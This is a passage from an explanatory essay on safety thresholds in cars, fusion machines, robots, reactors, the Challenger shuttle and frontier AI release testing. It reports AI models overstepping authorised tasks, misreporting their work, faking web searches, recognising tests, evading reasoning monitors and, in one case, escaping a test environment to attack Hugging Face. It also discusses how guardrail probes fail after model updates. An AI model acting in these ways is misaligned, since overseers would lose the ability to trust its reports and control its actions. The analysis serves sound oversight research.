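This is strong evidence that the gate could fail to warn an inattentive driver. It does not give a detection rate, because NHTSA studied crashes, and nobody knows how many drivers looked up after a warning and avoided one. The number of crashes is also uncertain, because Tesla mostly received data only on crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in 18 per cent of crashes reported to the police.

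On 12 December 2023, Tesla filed a recall that covered about 2 million cars. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists the changes, which Tesla made through software:

- larger and more prominent warnings on two models;
- closer monitoring just after the driver switches Autopilot on;
- stricter requirements near traffic lights and stop signs away from highways;
- a one-week suspension of Autopilot for drivers whom it had repeatedly shut out for inattention;
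- an optional setting that makes it clearer when Autopilot has stopped steering.

Most of these changes tightened the threshold or strengthened the protective action. Within five months NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether they worked. It had found 20 crashes of cars with the new software. That count is hard to interpret without knowing how far those cars had driven, and NHTSA asked Tesla for the distance. NHTSA also tested cars with the cabin camera covered and could not identify any difference in when the warnings began before and after the recall.

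Many Teslas now use the cabin camera to monitor the driver. *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (Claims Journal, September 2026) reported that Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi had written to the transport secretary about 43 videos, 17 of them from 2026, that appear to show people asleep in moving Teslas. The videos suggest that drivers can get past the monitoring, but they don't show how often this happens. Krishnamoorthi asked whether NHTSA had tested the system with the camera blocked or with drivers in hats or sunglasses.

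The letter also questioned the protective action. According to EcoloAuto's *Somnolence détectée, FSD suggéré* (2026), a Tesla software update displayed the message "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD". Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more capable system, also needs an attentive driver. If the camera has correctly detected drowsiness, the message recommends a system that the driver is in no state to supervise.

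The best evidence on camera monitoring comes from Ford's BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain roads. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), by the US National Transportation Safety Board, examines two BlueCruise crashes in 2024 that killed three people. The system tracks the driver's gaze with a camera and gives its first warning after 5 continuous seconds of looking away, but a 0.2-second glance at the road restarts the count.

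In San Antonio, Texas, a Ford travelling at 74.7 mph hit a stationary car. In the 5 seconds before the crash, the driver looked at the road for 1 second, in glances of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds, and at the car's central screen for the other 4. The monitoring system classified him as attentive, with medium to high confidence, and gave no warning. Under this rule, a driver could look at the screen for 4.8 seconds, glance up for 0.2 seconds and repeat this for an hour, looking away 96 per cent of the time without getting a warning.

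In the San Antonio crash, the camera recorded the driver's glances well, but the rule that turned them into a warning was faulty. Ford could fix that rule by adding up short glances over a longer period, as the NTSB recommends. In the Philadelphia crash, the driver was probably using a phone, and the system could not distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in front of it, so no change to the timer would have helped. Gaze is a better proxy for attention than a hand on the wheel, but still an imperfect one.

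### Fusion: a warning of 15 milliseconds

A *tokamak* is a ring-shaped machine that uses a magnetic field to hold plasma, a very hot, electrically charged gas. Physicists hope to generate power by fusing atoms in the plasma. Sometimes the plasma suddenly escapes control and releases its heat and current into the machine, which can damage it. These *disruptions* have many possible triggers, including instabilities, impurities and equipment faults, and physicists cannot yet reliably calculate from theory when one will happen. But they can train a program to predict disruptions from measurements of past runs. When it predicts one, the control system can act to soften it, for instance by injecting gas that makes the plasma radiate its energy over the whole wall.

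*A real-time disruption prediction and mitigation system for the EXL-50U spherical torus* (2026) tested such a gate on a compact variant of the standard tokamak. The researchers chose the alarm rule by trying different thresholds and warning times on earlier runs. They then kept it unchanged and counted any alarm that came less than 15 milliseconds before the disruption as a miss, which many tests of gates do not do.

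In 160 live runs, the system caught 42 of 51 disruptions (82 per cent) and raised false alarms in 18 of the 109 harmless runs (17 per cent). With so few disruptions, the true detection rate could easily be from about 70 to 90 per cent.

On this machine, 42 of the 60 alarms were real, because almost a third of the runs ended in disruption. A power plant could not operate with that many disruptions. If only 1 run in 100 disrupted and the error rates stayed the same, about 5 per cent of alarms would be real, and the plant would interrupt one harmless run in six.

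Deciding what the program should learn is part of the difficulty. Most predictors treat every moment within a fixed time before a disruption as dangerous and every other moment as safe. Others use *survival analysis*, which estimates how long the plasma will last and covers the whole period up to the disruption, although operators can act on only a short part of it. *Horizon-Aware Early Event Prediction for Tokamak Disruption Alarms* (2026) compares these two older approaches with two methods from early warning in hospitals that concentrate on the period that matters for an alarm. It tests all four on three tokamaks under the same rules.

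Moving a predictor to another machine is harder still. Tokamaks differ in size, shape and instruments, so the same reading can mean different things. A new machine also has few disruptions to learn from at first, and its operators want to avoid more. Zhu, Rea and colleagues (2021) trained a predictor on more than a thousand runs from two American tokamaks, plus data from EAST in China that included only 20 disruptions. It reached an AUROC of 0.959 on EAST, which suggests that much of what a predictor learns on one machine is useful on another. But the training data also included thousands of EAST runs without disruptions, which a new machine would not have. AUROC also measures only how well the predictor ranks runs by risk, so the result does not show that an alarm threshold set on one machine would work on another.

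Even a single machine can change over time. *Interpretable statistical feature engineering for early disruption prediction* (2026), a paper on the Indian tokamak ADITYA, cites earlier work on predicting disruptions at HL-3, a new Chinese tokamak whose data were still drifting.

### Robots: a probe against disagreement

A *vision-language-action model* takes camera images and a written instruction and produces a robot's movements. It can begin a task sensibly and then go wrong when something changes in the image. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) examines whether the model's activations give warning of such failures. The 7-billion-parameter model OpenVLA was tested 20 times on each of five simulated tasks. It succeeded in 57 of the 100 attempts with normal images. When a black rectangle covered part of the image, it succeeded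 in only 17.

Mahato and Ren trained a linear probe on the activations to recognise the steps just before a failure. They compared it with a simpler signal that does not use the model's internal states. A program makes several slightly altered copies of the current image, gets an action from the model for each and measures how much the actions disagree. The idea is that small changes to the image should easily change the robot's action when the model is uncertain.

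The best probe picked out the steps before a failure with an AUROC of 0.972, while disagreement scored 0.496, which is no better than chance. Disagreement may do poorly because a robot can be consistently wrong. If the rectangle hides the cup it should pick up, all the altered images may lead to the same useless movement.

But the comparison favours the probe, because its training data came from the same tasks, starting positions and random seed as the test, while the disagreement signal had no training. The probe may partly have recognised familiar situations. Mahato and Ren therefore claim only that the activations contain information about these failures, not that the probe would predict new ones. They also did not test a monitor that uses only the images, which might have performed as well as the probe.

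The probe was much weaker on images that shifted from side to side, with an AUROC of 0.689. This is still better than chance, so the probe had learned more than how to detect a black rectangle, but it might have learned to detect poor images in general. A third test altered the colours, but the robot never failed, so the test could not measure how well the probe detects failures.

The score also triggered frequent warnings when the images were normal. Mahato and Ren set the threshold so that 5 per cent of steps with normal images would exceed it, and a warning began after two steps in a row above the threshold. The best probe still averaged 3.32 warnings per attempt. Judging by the reported figures, an attempt lasted about 380 steps, so about 19 would exceed the threshold. Some of the warnings may have been justified, since the robot often failed with normal images too. But Mahato and Ren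 had used the same attempts to set the threshold, so new attempts could produce more warnings.

The researchers also tried three simple responses: pausing the robot while a warning lasted, ending the attempt, and repeating the previous movement. None of these helps a robot that cannot see the cup. With the rectangle in place, the robot that paused received about 10 warnings per attempt, and after each pause the same model resumed control with its view still blocked.

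## Tests that decide whether a frontier model is released

The gates in cars, clinics and fusion machines act while something is running. Developers of the most capable AI models, called frontier models, also use release gates, which work like the rabbit test for injections. The developer tests a model before release, compares the results with a stated threshold, and then releases the model, releases it with restrictions or holds it back.

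Language models are tested mostly with written questions and staged tasks, which are further from the actual harm than a rabbit test, where the animal receives the same product a patient would. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for one such model, covers refusals, invented facts, obedience to restrictions and deception of users, among other topics. Its assessment of dangerous capabilities begins on page 71.

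### From a score to a harm

Some tests measure a *capability*, or what the model can do when someone pushes it, such as breaking into a computer network. Others measure a *tendency*, such as how often the model misreports its own work. In both cases, the developer has to predict harm from a score, and the evidence is stronger for some steps in that reasoning than for others.

| Step | How it can fail | What researchers have measured |
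|---|---|---|
| From the score to a capability or tendency | The model behaves differently in tests, or testers fail to draw out its full ability | How often models recognise tests |
| From there to behaviour in use | Real requests differ from test questions | Forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, compared with rates after release |
| From behaviour to harm | People cannot use the help, or another safeguard stops them | Whether AI help improved beginners' laboratory work |

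Developers fear that a model could help a beginner make a biological weapon. They cannot test this directly, so they ask models hard questions about laboratory problems. On the *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), OpenAI's o3 answered 43.8 per cent of the questions correctly, while expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 per cent on questions matched to their specialities.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial of whether models from that period helped beginners with laboratory work. One group could use AI models, and the other had only the internet. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the whole series of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. In a later analysis, its estimated success rate on a typical task was 1.4 times the other group's,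 with a 95 per cent range of 0.74 to 2.62.

A model that beat experts on a written test gave beginners at most modest help in the laboratory. A gate based on the written score would have erred on the side of caution by acting early. But the trial's range of estimates includes a considerable benefit, and models have improved a lot since mid-2025, so the trial cannot show how much a current model would help.

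### Replaying real conversations

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI measured how well a test before release predicted a model's behaviour in use. They took recent conversations with a released model, removed identifying details and cut each one off after a user message. The unreleased model then wrote the next reply. A grader, another language model with instructions for spotting each kind of misbehaviour, labelled the replies, and the share of bad ones was the forecast. To check the forecast, the same grader labelled replies from real use after release.

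The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including banned sexual content and lying about tool use. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered their forecasts before release. They later improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective.

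A developer deciding on a release wants to know whether a problem will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's standard tests for banned content, which consist of real requests that had led earlier models to misbehave. Across three releases, the real rate of some kind of banned content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92 per cent) and the standard tests in 7 (54 per cent). The gap was much narrower when smaller changes were included, with the simulation correct in 20 of 27 cases and the standard tests in 16.

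Three of the standard tests' six misses involved extremism. No model had failed any of the extremism tests, so the score stayed at zero and couldn't show that the real rate rose, fell and rose again.

Predicting the actual rate was harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5 times, so a forecast of 10 cases per 100,000 replies would typically mean a real rate of about 7 or 15. For GPT-5.4, though, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that each problem would be as common as with the previous model. It was more accurate mainly in categories where the rate changed a lot, beating that assumption in 8 of 11.

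The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. A developer that withheld any model forecast to exceed 10 cases per 100,000 would have let this one through. To allow for a 21-fold error, as engineers allow for instrument error in a reactor's setpoint, the developer would have to lower that limit to about 0.5.

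Williams and colleagues trace most of the large errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, and expect better engineering to reduce them. Agents that write code are harder to test because one task can involve hundreds of commands. Running those commands on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict, so the researchers had a language model simulate the tools' replies. When this simulator had the original conversation, the code and records of past replies, another model asked to pick the real run from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

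The study validates a forecast of what the grader will find. If the grader misses a kind of deception, it misses it both before and after release, so the forecast still looks accurate. For misaligned behaviour, the grader also reads the model's written reasoning, which may not always reveal its intentions.

The method mostly cannot measure rare or new harms. OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and any test for rare events has a similar limit. At that rate, a service with a billion messages a day would have 5,000 cases daily.

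Another reason new harms are difficult to detect is that old conversations contain what people asked of an older model, and people may ask a more capable one for things nobody requested before. The automated audit would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model that introduced it, but this is one fairly common behaviour, identified in hindsight. OpenAI presents the simulation as a supplement to tests with hostile or unusual requests.

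### Models that recognise tests

A release gate relies on a model behaving in tests as it will in use. To check how easily a model can spot tests, Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 98.9 to 100 per cent of the records from standard tests as tests, compared with 5.4 per cent of real conversations and 5.1 per cent of simulated ones. The standard tests covered coding, mathematics and alignment, unlike the banned-content tests in the forecasting comparison. The model often relied on simple clues, such as exam-style wording.

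A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested unprompted, or act on it, so the researchers also searched the model's reasoning for thoughts about how others would check or grade its work. They found such thoughts in 0.12 per cent of real conversations but 62 to 76 per cent of alignment tests. This makes good results on those tests weaker evidence, although the figures don't show how much the model's behaviour changed.

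Newer models may be worse in this respect. According to OpenAI's safety report for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, that model showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes proposed OpenAI guidelines under which developers would track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds for that recognition that block further progress. This could work if developers respond by making the tests more realistic. If they instead train the model to stop mentioning tests, they risk repeating what happened at Google, where a model mentioned fewer of its shortcuts after an accidental penalty.

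### What happens at a threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decision.

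Crossing a threshold does not necessarily stop a release. OpenAI judged that GPT-6.2 Astra met the Critical level for cybersecurity and the High level for biology and for AI self-improvement, and released it with stronger safeguards. When crossing a threshold leads to a requirement for stronger safeguards, the requirement protects people only if those safeguards work.

Some hazards also arise before a model reaches a release gate. In July 2026, an OpenAI model under test broke out of its environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A month later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that its unreleased Astra model might reach the Critical cybersecurity level. The company had paused work on Astra until it met stricter security controls, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI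 Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) sets out three stages, which are research, use by employees and release to the public, and a model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. During research, when OpenAI is least sure how a model will behave, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, and it trains frontier models without live internet access. As the model gets more access, the safety argument has to depend more on the model's own behaviour.

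Other developers have used similar thresholds. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" and sets alert thresholds for its tests to warn that a model may reach one of these levels before the next round of testing. The gap between an alert threshold and a critical capability level serves the same purpose as the gap between a reactor's setpoint and its analytical limit.

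Anthropic's 2025 policy required stronger protections for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. In May 2025, its tests did not show that Claude Opus 4 had this ability, but Anthropic could no longer rule it out, so it released the model with the stronger protections, as it would have after a positive result. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy.

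### The model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on 28 September it said it had shelved the model because internal tests showed that the model did not meet the company's standards. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model sometimes went beyond its authorised task without checking and did not always report accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

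The model had improved in other ways. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that it was less likely to give up when a task became hard. This persistence may be connected to the failure, since a model that keeps trying has more chances to overstep its instructions. A single overall score could have hidden the failure by averaging it with the improvements.

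GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two safety tests, but Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the original news report did not name the tests. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) covers the release of GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later. This model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 partly because of a similar fault. Without the names of the tests and the required scores, outsiders can't tell whether the new model passed a standard that the old one had failed, or by how much.

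### The case for acting on imperfect tests

Until tests are fully validated, a developer that waits for them must either release models without a gate or release nothing. The cost comparison for the cement works' fan also applies here. Suppose holding a model for two months costs $200 million, and releasing it with a serious fault would cost $20 billion. Holding it is cheaper if the chance of such a fault is above about 1 per cent, and a fairly weak test can raise a reasonable estimate of that chance above this level. The developer can also reverse a delay, unlike many of the harms a faulty model could cause.

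A test also has to meet a lower standard to compare a model with its predecessor than to predict how often the model will fail. OpenAI could see that GPT-6.1 was worse than its predecessor without knowing how often it would exceed its instructions in real use. The weakness of this rule is that a new model can be more dangerous than its predecessor at the same score, because it may have access to more systems or be better at recognising the test. thezvi argues that similar scores from a more capable model indicate that safety has worsened, because tests become more misleading as capability grows.

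### Who sets the threshold

A nuclear regulator has to accept the margin that a reactor's owner leaves before a boiling crisis, whereas AI developers mostly write their own thresholds, run most of the tests and judge the results. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal for the United States, objects that companies decide for themselves which models are dangerous and how much protection is enough. It calls for government agencies to define hazard levels, as they do for nuclear facilities, and for independent examiners to work inside the companies.

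The leaders who can reject a safety recommendation have a conflict of interest, because they are also responsible for the company's revenue. They can also revise the thresholds. In August, OpenAI reported Astra's possible Critical rating and said in the same announcement that it was updating its framework. A revision may well be justified when models change this fast, but outsiders have little way of checking. OpenAI did hold back GPT-6.1 at some commercial cost, so its gate can stop a product, but one known case is little evidence about the models that passed.

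Governments may not be ready to take over release testing. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), finds that AI progress has outpaced several of the practices for managing risk. The institute wants to help the industry develop standards rather than impose requirements.

Laboratories that share a threshold also need to measure the same signal. OpenAI's leaders have proposed common limits based partly on *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the company's chief scientist acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its own values, but nobody outside the company can verify them. Perplexity is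 a proxy for capability, so it indicates potential harm only indirectly.

OpenAI acknowledges that the most informative evidence about a model often comes from private conversations that only its developer holds. When Williams and colleagues ran their simulation on WildChat, a public collection of older conversations, its estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 on recent private data. That is accurate enough for an outside group to notice a large problem, at least in ordinary chat.

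In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations work with some of its internal resources. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of an earlier promise to give evaluators the same access as employees.

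### What a safety case adds

Given only a test result, readers have to guess why it should mean the model is safe. In a safety case, the developer must write out the claims that connect the result to that conclusion and give evidence for each, as the NRC staff did for boiling formulas.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new abilities emerge unpredictably, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines apply only to such training. A case for releasing a model would also have to cover how the public might use it.

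The work that Apollo is doing at OpenAI shows how such an argument fits together. It will assess four claims about whether models could secretly work against their developers:

- Training did not reward models for undermining their developers.
- Strong tests do not provoke such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The claims depend on one another. A clean record from internal use is good evidence only if monitors would have detected an attempt to undermine people, so the third claim depends partly on the fourth. The second claim is weaker if models recognise the tests. GPT-6.2 Astra's results on evading monitors and recognising tests therefore weaken more than one part of the argument, even if the model has never tried to undermine anyone.

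## When conditions change after the gate was validated

Developers test each new AI model before release, but a gate that stays in place for years may never be retested. Its threshold can become wrong even while all its instruments read correctly, because the same reading now corresponds to a different level of danger. This differs from instrument drift, in which the readings themselves become wrong.

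### Fuel cladding and the 17 per cent limit

If a large pipe breaks in a water-cooled reactor, the water escapes and the fuel rods heat up in steam, which oxidises their metal cladding. Emergency pumps then flood the core and suddenly chill the cladding. It will hold together if it can still bend a little, but if it is brittle it may shatter and spill fuel pellets, which makes the core much harder to cool.

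In 1973, US regulators set two limits to prevent this. In simulations of such an accident, the cladding must not get hotter than 2,200 °F (1,204 °C), and oxidation must not consume more than 17 per cent of its thickness. A plant design that exceeds either limit does not meet the rules, so the limits act as a gate. They cover a much rarer event than the boiling limit does.

The limits came from tests on new cladding. Researchers heated pieces of tube in steam, cooled them, and squeezed rings of the metal to see whether they bent or cracked. Cladding within both limits could still bend somewhat.

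The 17 per cent limit on cladding oxidation is a proxy for embrittlement. The NRC's *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems Cladding Acceptance Criteria* (2014) explains that cladding becomes brittle because oxygen spreads into the metal beneath the surface oxide layer, not because of the layer itself. The oxide layer's growth and the spread of oxygen into the metal both speed up sharply with temperature, so the amount of oxidation indicates how long the metal has been hot enough to absorb oxygen.

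Years of use change this relationship. Cladding slowly corrodes in the reactor's water and absorbs some of the hydrogen that the corrosion releases. The hydrogen allows the metal to hold more oxygen and the oxygen to spread through it faster. Long-used cladding can therefore turn brittle at a level of oxidation that new cladding would survive.

The NRC began studying long-used fuel in the late 1990s. In one comparison, researchers heated new and long-used cladding of the same type in steam at about 1,200 °C. The new cladding turned brittle at 14 per cent oxidation, after about 300 seconds, and the used cladding at 7 per cent, after about 155 seconds. These percentages come from a newer formula, which puts the 1973 limit at about 13 per cent at this temperature, so new cladding was still just ductile at the limit, while used cladding had turned brittle at roughly half of it. The researchers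 quenched the new samples from 800 °C but let the used ones cool slowly, so the comparison was not perfectly matched.

Radiation also changes cladding during use, so this test alone could not show that hydrogen was responsible. Researchers therefore added hydrogen to cladding that had never been in a reactor. According to the NRC's draft guide *Establishing Analytical Limits for Zirconium-Based Alloy Cladding* (2026), this cladding turned brittle at the same level of oxidation as used cladding with the same hydrogen content. The alloy made little difference compared with hydrogen. When new, modern alloys resist embrittlement better than older ones, but as little as 100 parts per million of hydrogen cancels that advantage.

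The temperature limit could fail too. Used cladding with about 550 parts per million of hydrogen turned brittle while heating up, at 1,160 to 1,180 °C, below the limit of 1,204 °C.

The research also covered two processes that the old limits did not address. The first, which American researchers first noticed in 1977, is that oxygen can enter the cladding from the fuel pellets inside it. The second is that the normally protective oxide can change structure and crack after a long time at around 1,000 °C, letting in large amounts of hydrogen.

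The NRC published the findings in 2008, and in 2012 it finished a review confirming that every operating reactor was safe. Long-used fuel usually gives off less heat, so it would stay cooler in an accident, and the plants' calculations included other cautious assumptions. These margins compensated for the flaw in the limit, but a design with brittle cladding could still have met the limit.

### Eighteen years of rule-making

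In March 2014, the NRC proposed replacing the 17 per cent limit. Plants would have to keep each type of cladding below the temperature and heating time at which tests showed it turned brittle. They would also have to test regularly for oxide cracking, because when the oxide cracks depends partly on manufacturing details such as surface roughness.

Staff sent a final draft to the agency's commissioners in 2016. The commissioners returned it on 11 April 2024 and asked for an approach that took more account of how likely each kind of accident was.

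The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a much broader proposal from July 2026, moves the findings into a new set of requirements that plant owners could choose to adopt. Owners have a reason to adopt them because doing so would let them analyse the largest and least likely pipe breaks with less cautious assumptions. The accompanying draft guide sets an oxidation limit that falls steeply as hydrogen rises to 400 parts per million, then more gradually. At or above that level, the highest permitted temperature drops to 2,050 °F (1,121 °C).

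Owners who do not adopt the new requirements would keep the 1973 limits, and the NRC would continue to assess their safety every year. The NRC's February schedule, *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026), listed 23 November as the publication date for the final rule. By July the agency's chairman expected the commissioners to review it around the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

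The yearly assessments are a reasonable stopgap because they compare each plant with the new findings as well as the old limits. But the written rule still sets the same limits for new and long-used cladding, so the protection depends on the NRC repeating the assessments.

### Challenger and the eroded seals

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two solid rocket boosters. A pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint. From 1981, technicians inspecting recovered boosters sometimes found that hot gas had eroded an O-ring.

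Engineers came to treat the depth of this erosion as a measure of safety. In an experiment, they had to cut a ring to a depth of one radius before it failed. On a flight in January 1985, gas eroded a ring to only a third of that depth, and the engineers called this a safety factor of three.

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, rejected this reasoning in an appendix to the commission's report. A bridge with a safety factor of three can carry three times its expected load without damage. If the expected load cracks a beam a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing. The designers had not intended the rings to erode, so Feynman called erosion "a clue that something was wrong".

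He also criticised the formula engineers used to predict erosion. They had fitted it to test data without understanding the process. Some measurements were twice as high as the fitted curve, so erosion twice as deep as predicted was plausible even under familiar conditions.

Challenger launched in colder conditions than any earlier shuttle. On the coldest previous launch, in January 1985, the seals were at about 53 °F (12 °C). The commission estimated that the coldest part of the joint that failed on Challenger was at about 28 °F (−2 °C). When a booster ignites, its joints open slightly and the seals must spring outwards to fill the gap. The commission found that a compressed seal recovered its shape five times as fast at 75 °F as at 30 °F.

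The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, recommended not launching with the seals below 53 °F. NASA managers challenged them, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the recommendation. The evidence about temperature looked weak because the discussion focused on flights with damaged seals, one of which had launched at 75 °F. The pattern was clearer once the commission included the undamaged flights. All four flights with seals at 63 °F or below had damage, compared with three of about 20 warmer flights.

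Even without that comparison, the engineers had a good argument. They could not prove that the seals would fail at 28 °F, but nobody had evidence that they would work, because the earlier flights had validated them down to 53 °F at best.

### Probes after a model update

When developers update a language model, an activation probe keeps its weights and threshold but receives different activations. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) measured how false alarms changed across 16 updates of publicly available models.

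They trained probes to recognise harmful requests and set each threshold to give false alarms on 1 per cent of harmless requests. They then ran the same requests through the updated model without changing the probe or the threshold. They ran 18 tests in total, with two of the updates tested on two data sets. The false alarm rate at least doubled in ten tests and fell by more than half in one.

False alarms rose most when the version of Mistral-7B trained to follow instructions replaced the basic version, from 1.01 to 15.12 per cent of harmless requests. The probe's AUROC fell by only 0.0058, from 0.917 to 0.911, and no other test had a larger AUROC change in either direction.

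For example, suppose the scores of harmless requests follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores of harmful requests have the same spread but a mean of 2, and the threshold is 2.33. An update then shifts every score up or down by the same amount.

| Change in every score | False alarm rate | Detection rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 37% | 0.92 |
| Up by 1.3 | 15% | 83% | 0.92 |
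| Down by 1.3 | 0.01% | 5% | 0.92 |

Adding the same number to every score does not change their order, so the AUROC stays the same, but it changes how many scores reach the fixed threshold. The effect is large because few harmless scores lie above the threshold and many lie just below it.

Real updates also change the spread of the scores. Shire and Kim adjusted the old harmless scores to match the mean and spread after each update, then compared the resulting change in false alarms with the real one. The two changes agreed within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 comparisons, compared with 46 when Shire and Kim adjusted only the mean. In the 22 comparisons where the false alarm rate had clearly changed, adjusting both gave agreement within that factor in 17. Changes in the mean and spread therefore explain the change in false alarms in most cases.

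Updating Mistral's instruction-following model from version 0.1 to 0.2 had the opposite effect. False alarms fell to about a twentieth of their earlier rate, but the probe's detection rate also fell, from 73.8 to 36.5 per cent. Its AUROC barely changed, from 0.978 to 0.973. A drop in detection is harder to notice than a rise in false alarms, because users do not complain about attacks the gate missed.

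The results do not give a typical failure rate for updates. In the first group of nine tests, most updates turned a basic model into an instruction-following one, and false alarms at least doubled in eight tests. In the second group, most updates were to models that already followed instructions, and the false alarm rate doubled or halved in only three of nine tests. A company with a live product is more likely to make the second kind of update. But the researchers also formatted the requests differently in the two groups, so the kind of update may not explain the difference in results.

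### Checking and re-setting the threshold

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* proposed treating a probe as stale if, after an update, its AUROC has fallen by at least 0.05 or dropped below 0.70. None of the 18 probes met either criterion. Comparing the models' internal states also did not help much. For the update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, a standard measure of similarity stayed above 0.99, where 1 means identical, even though false alarms roughly tripled.

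A more direct check is to keep the harmless requests used to set the original threshold, run them through the updated model and count how many now reach that threshold. Shire and Kim tried this on 156 combinations of update, data set and model layer. The check identified 93.6 per cent of the cases in which the false alarm rate had doubled or halved, compared with 1.9 per cent for a check based on the AUROC criteria. It also cleared 88.6 per cent of the other cases.

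Developers can correct the threshold by scoring the same stored requests with the updated model and choosing a new threshold that 1 per cent of them reach. In the invented example, this would move the threshold from 2.33 to 3.63 after the upward shift. In the first group of nine tests, this method brought the average false alarm rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. Developers need no new labels because they already know the requests are harmless.

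Detection can still be poor after the repair. For the Mistral-7B update with the largest rise, the detection rate was 35.1 per cent after the repair, compared with 39.6 per cent before the update. Developers can measure the new detection rate only by testing the new threshold on harmful requests.

The repair also does not give 95 per cent confidence that the false alarm rate is below its target. With 1,000 stored requests, Shire and Kim's method puts the threshold near the tenth-highest score, which meets a 1 per cent target only on average. Developers who want that confidence would need to raise the threshold to the fifth-highest score, by the same reasoning as the 59-sample rule, and the gate would then catch fewer attacks.

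### Keeping a gate valid

Engineers can guard against such changes by recording the conditions under which they validated the gate and watching for departures from them. After every change, they should stop relying on the gate until they have measured its error rates at the threshold again.

The record should describe the test cases, including details that seem unimportant. In 1973, engineers could record that all the cladding was new without suspecting hydrogen. For the shuttle's seals, the record would include the lowest temperature at launch, and for a probe, the model version and the format of the requests. Engineers should also keep the test cases, because developers can't reset a probe's threshold using harmless requests they have deleted.

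A model update or an unusually cold morning happens on a known date, so it can trigger a new test automatically. Corrosion builds up over years without a distinct event, so engineers need to schedule regular checks or measure it directly.

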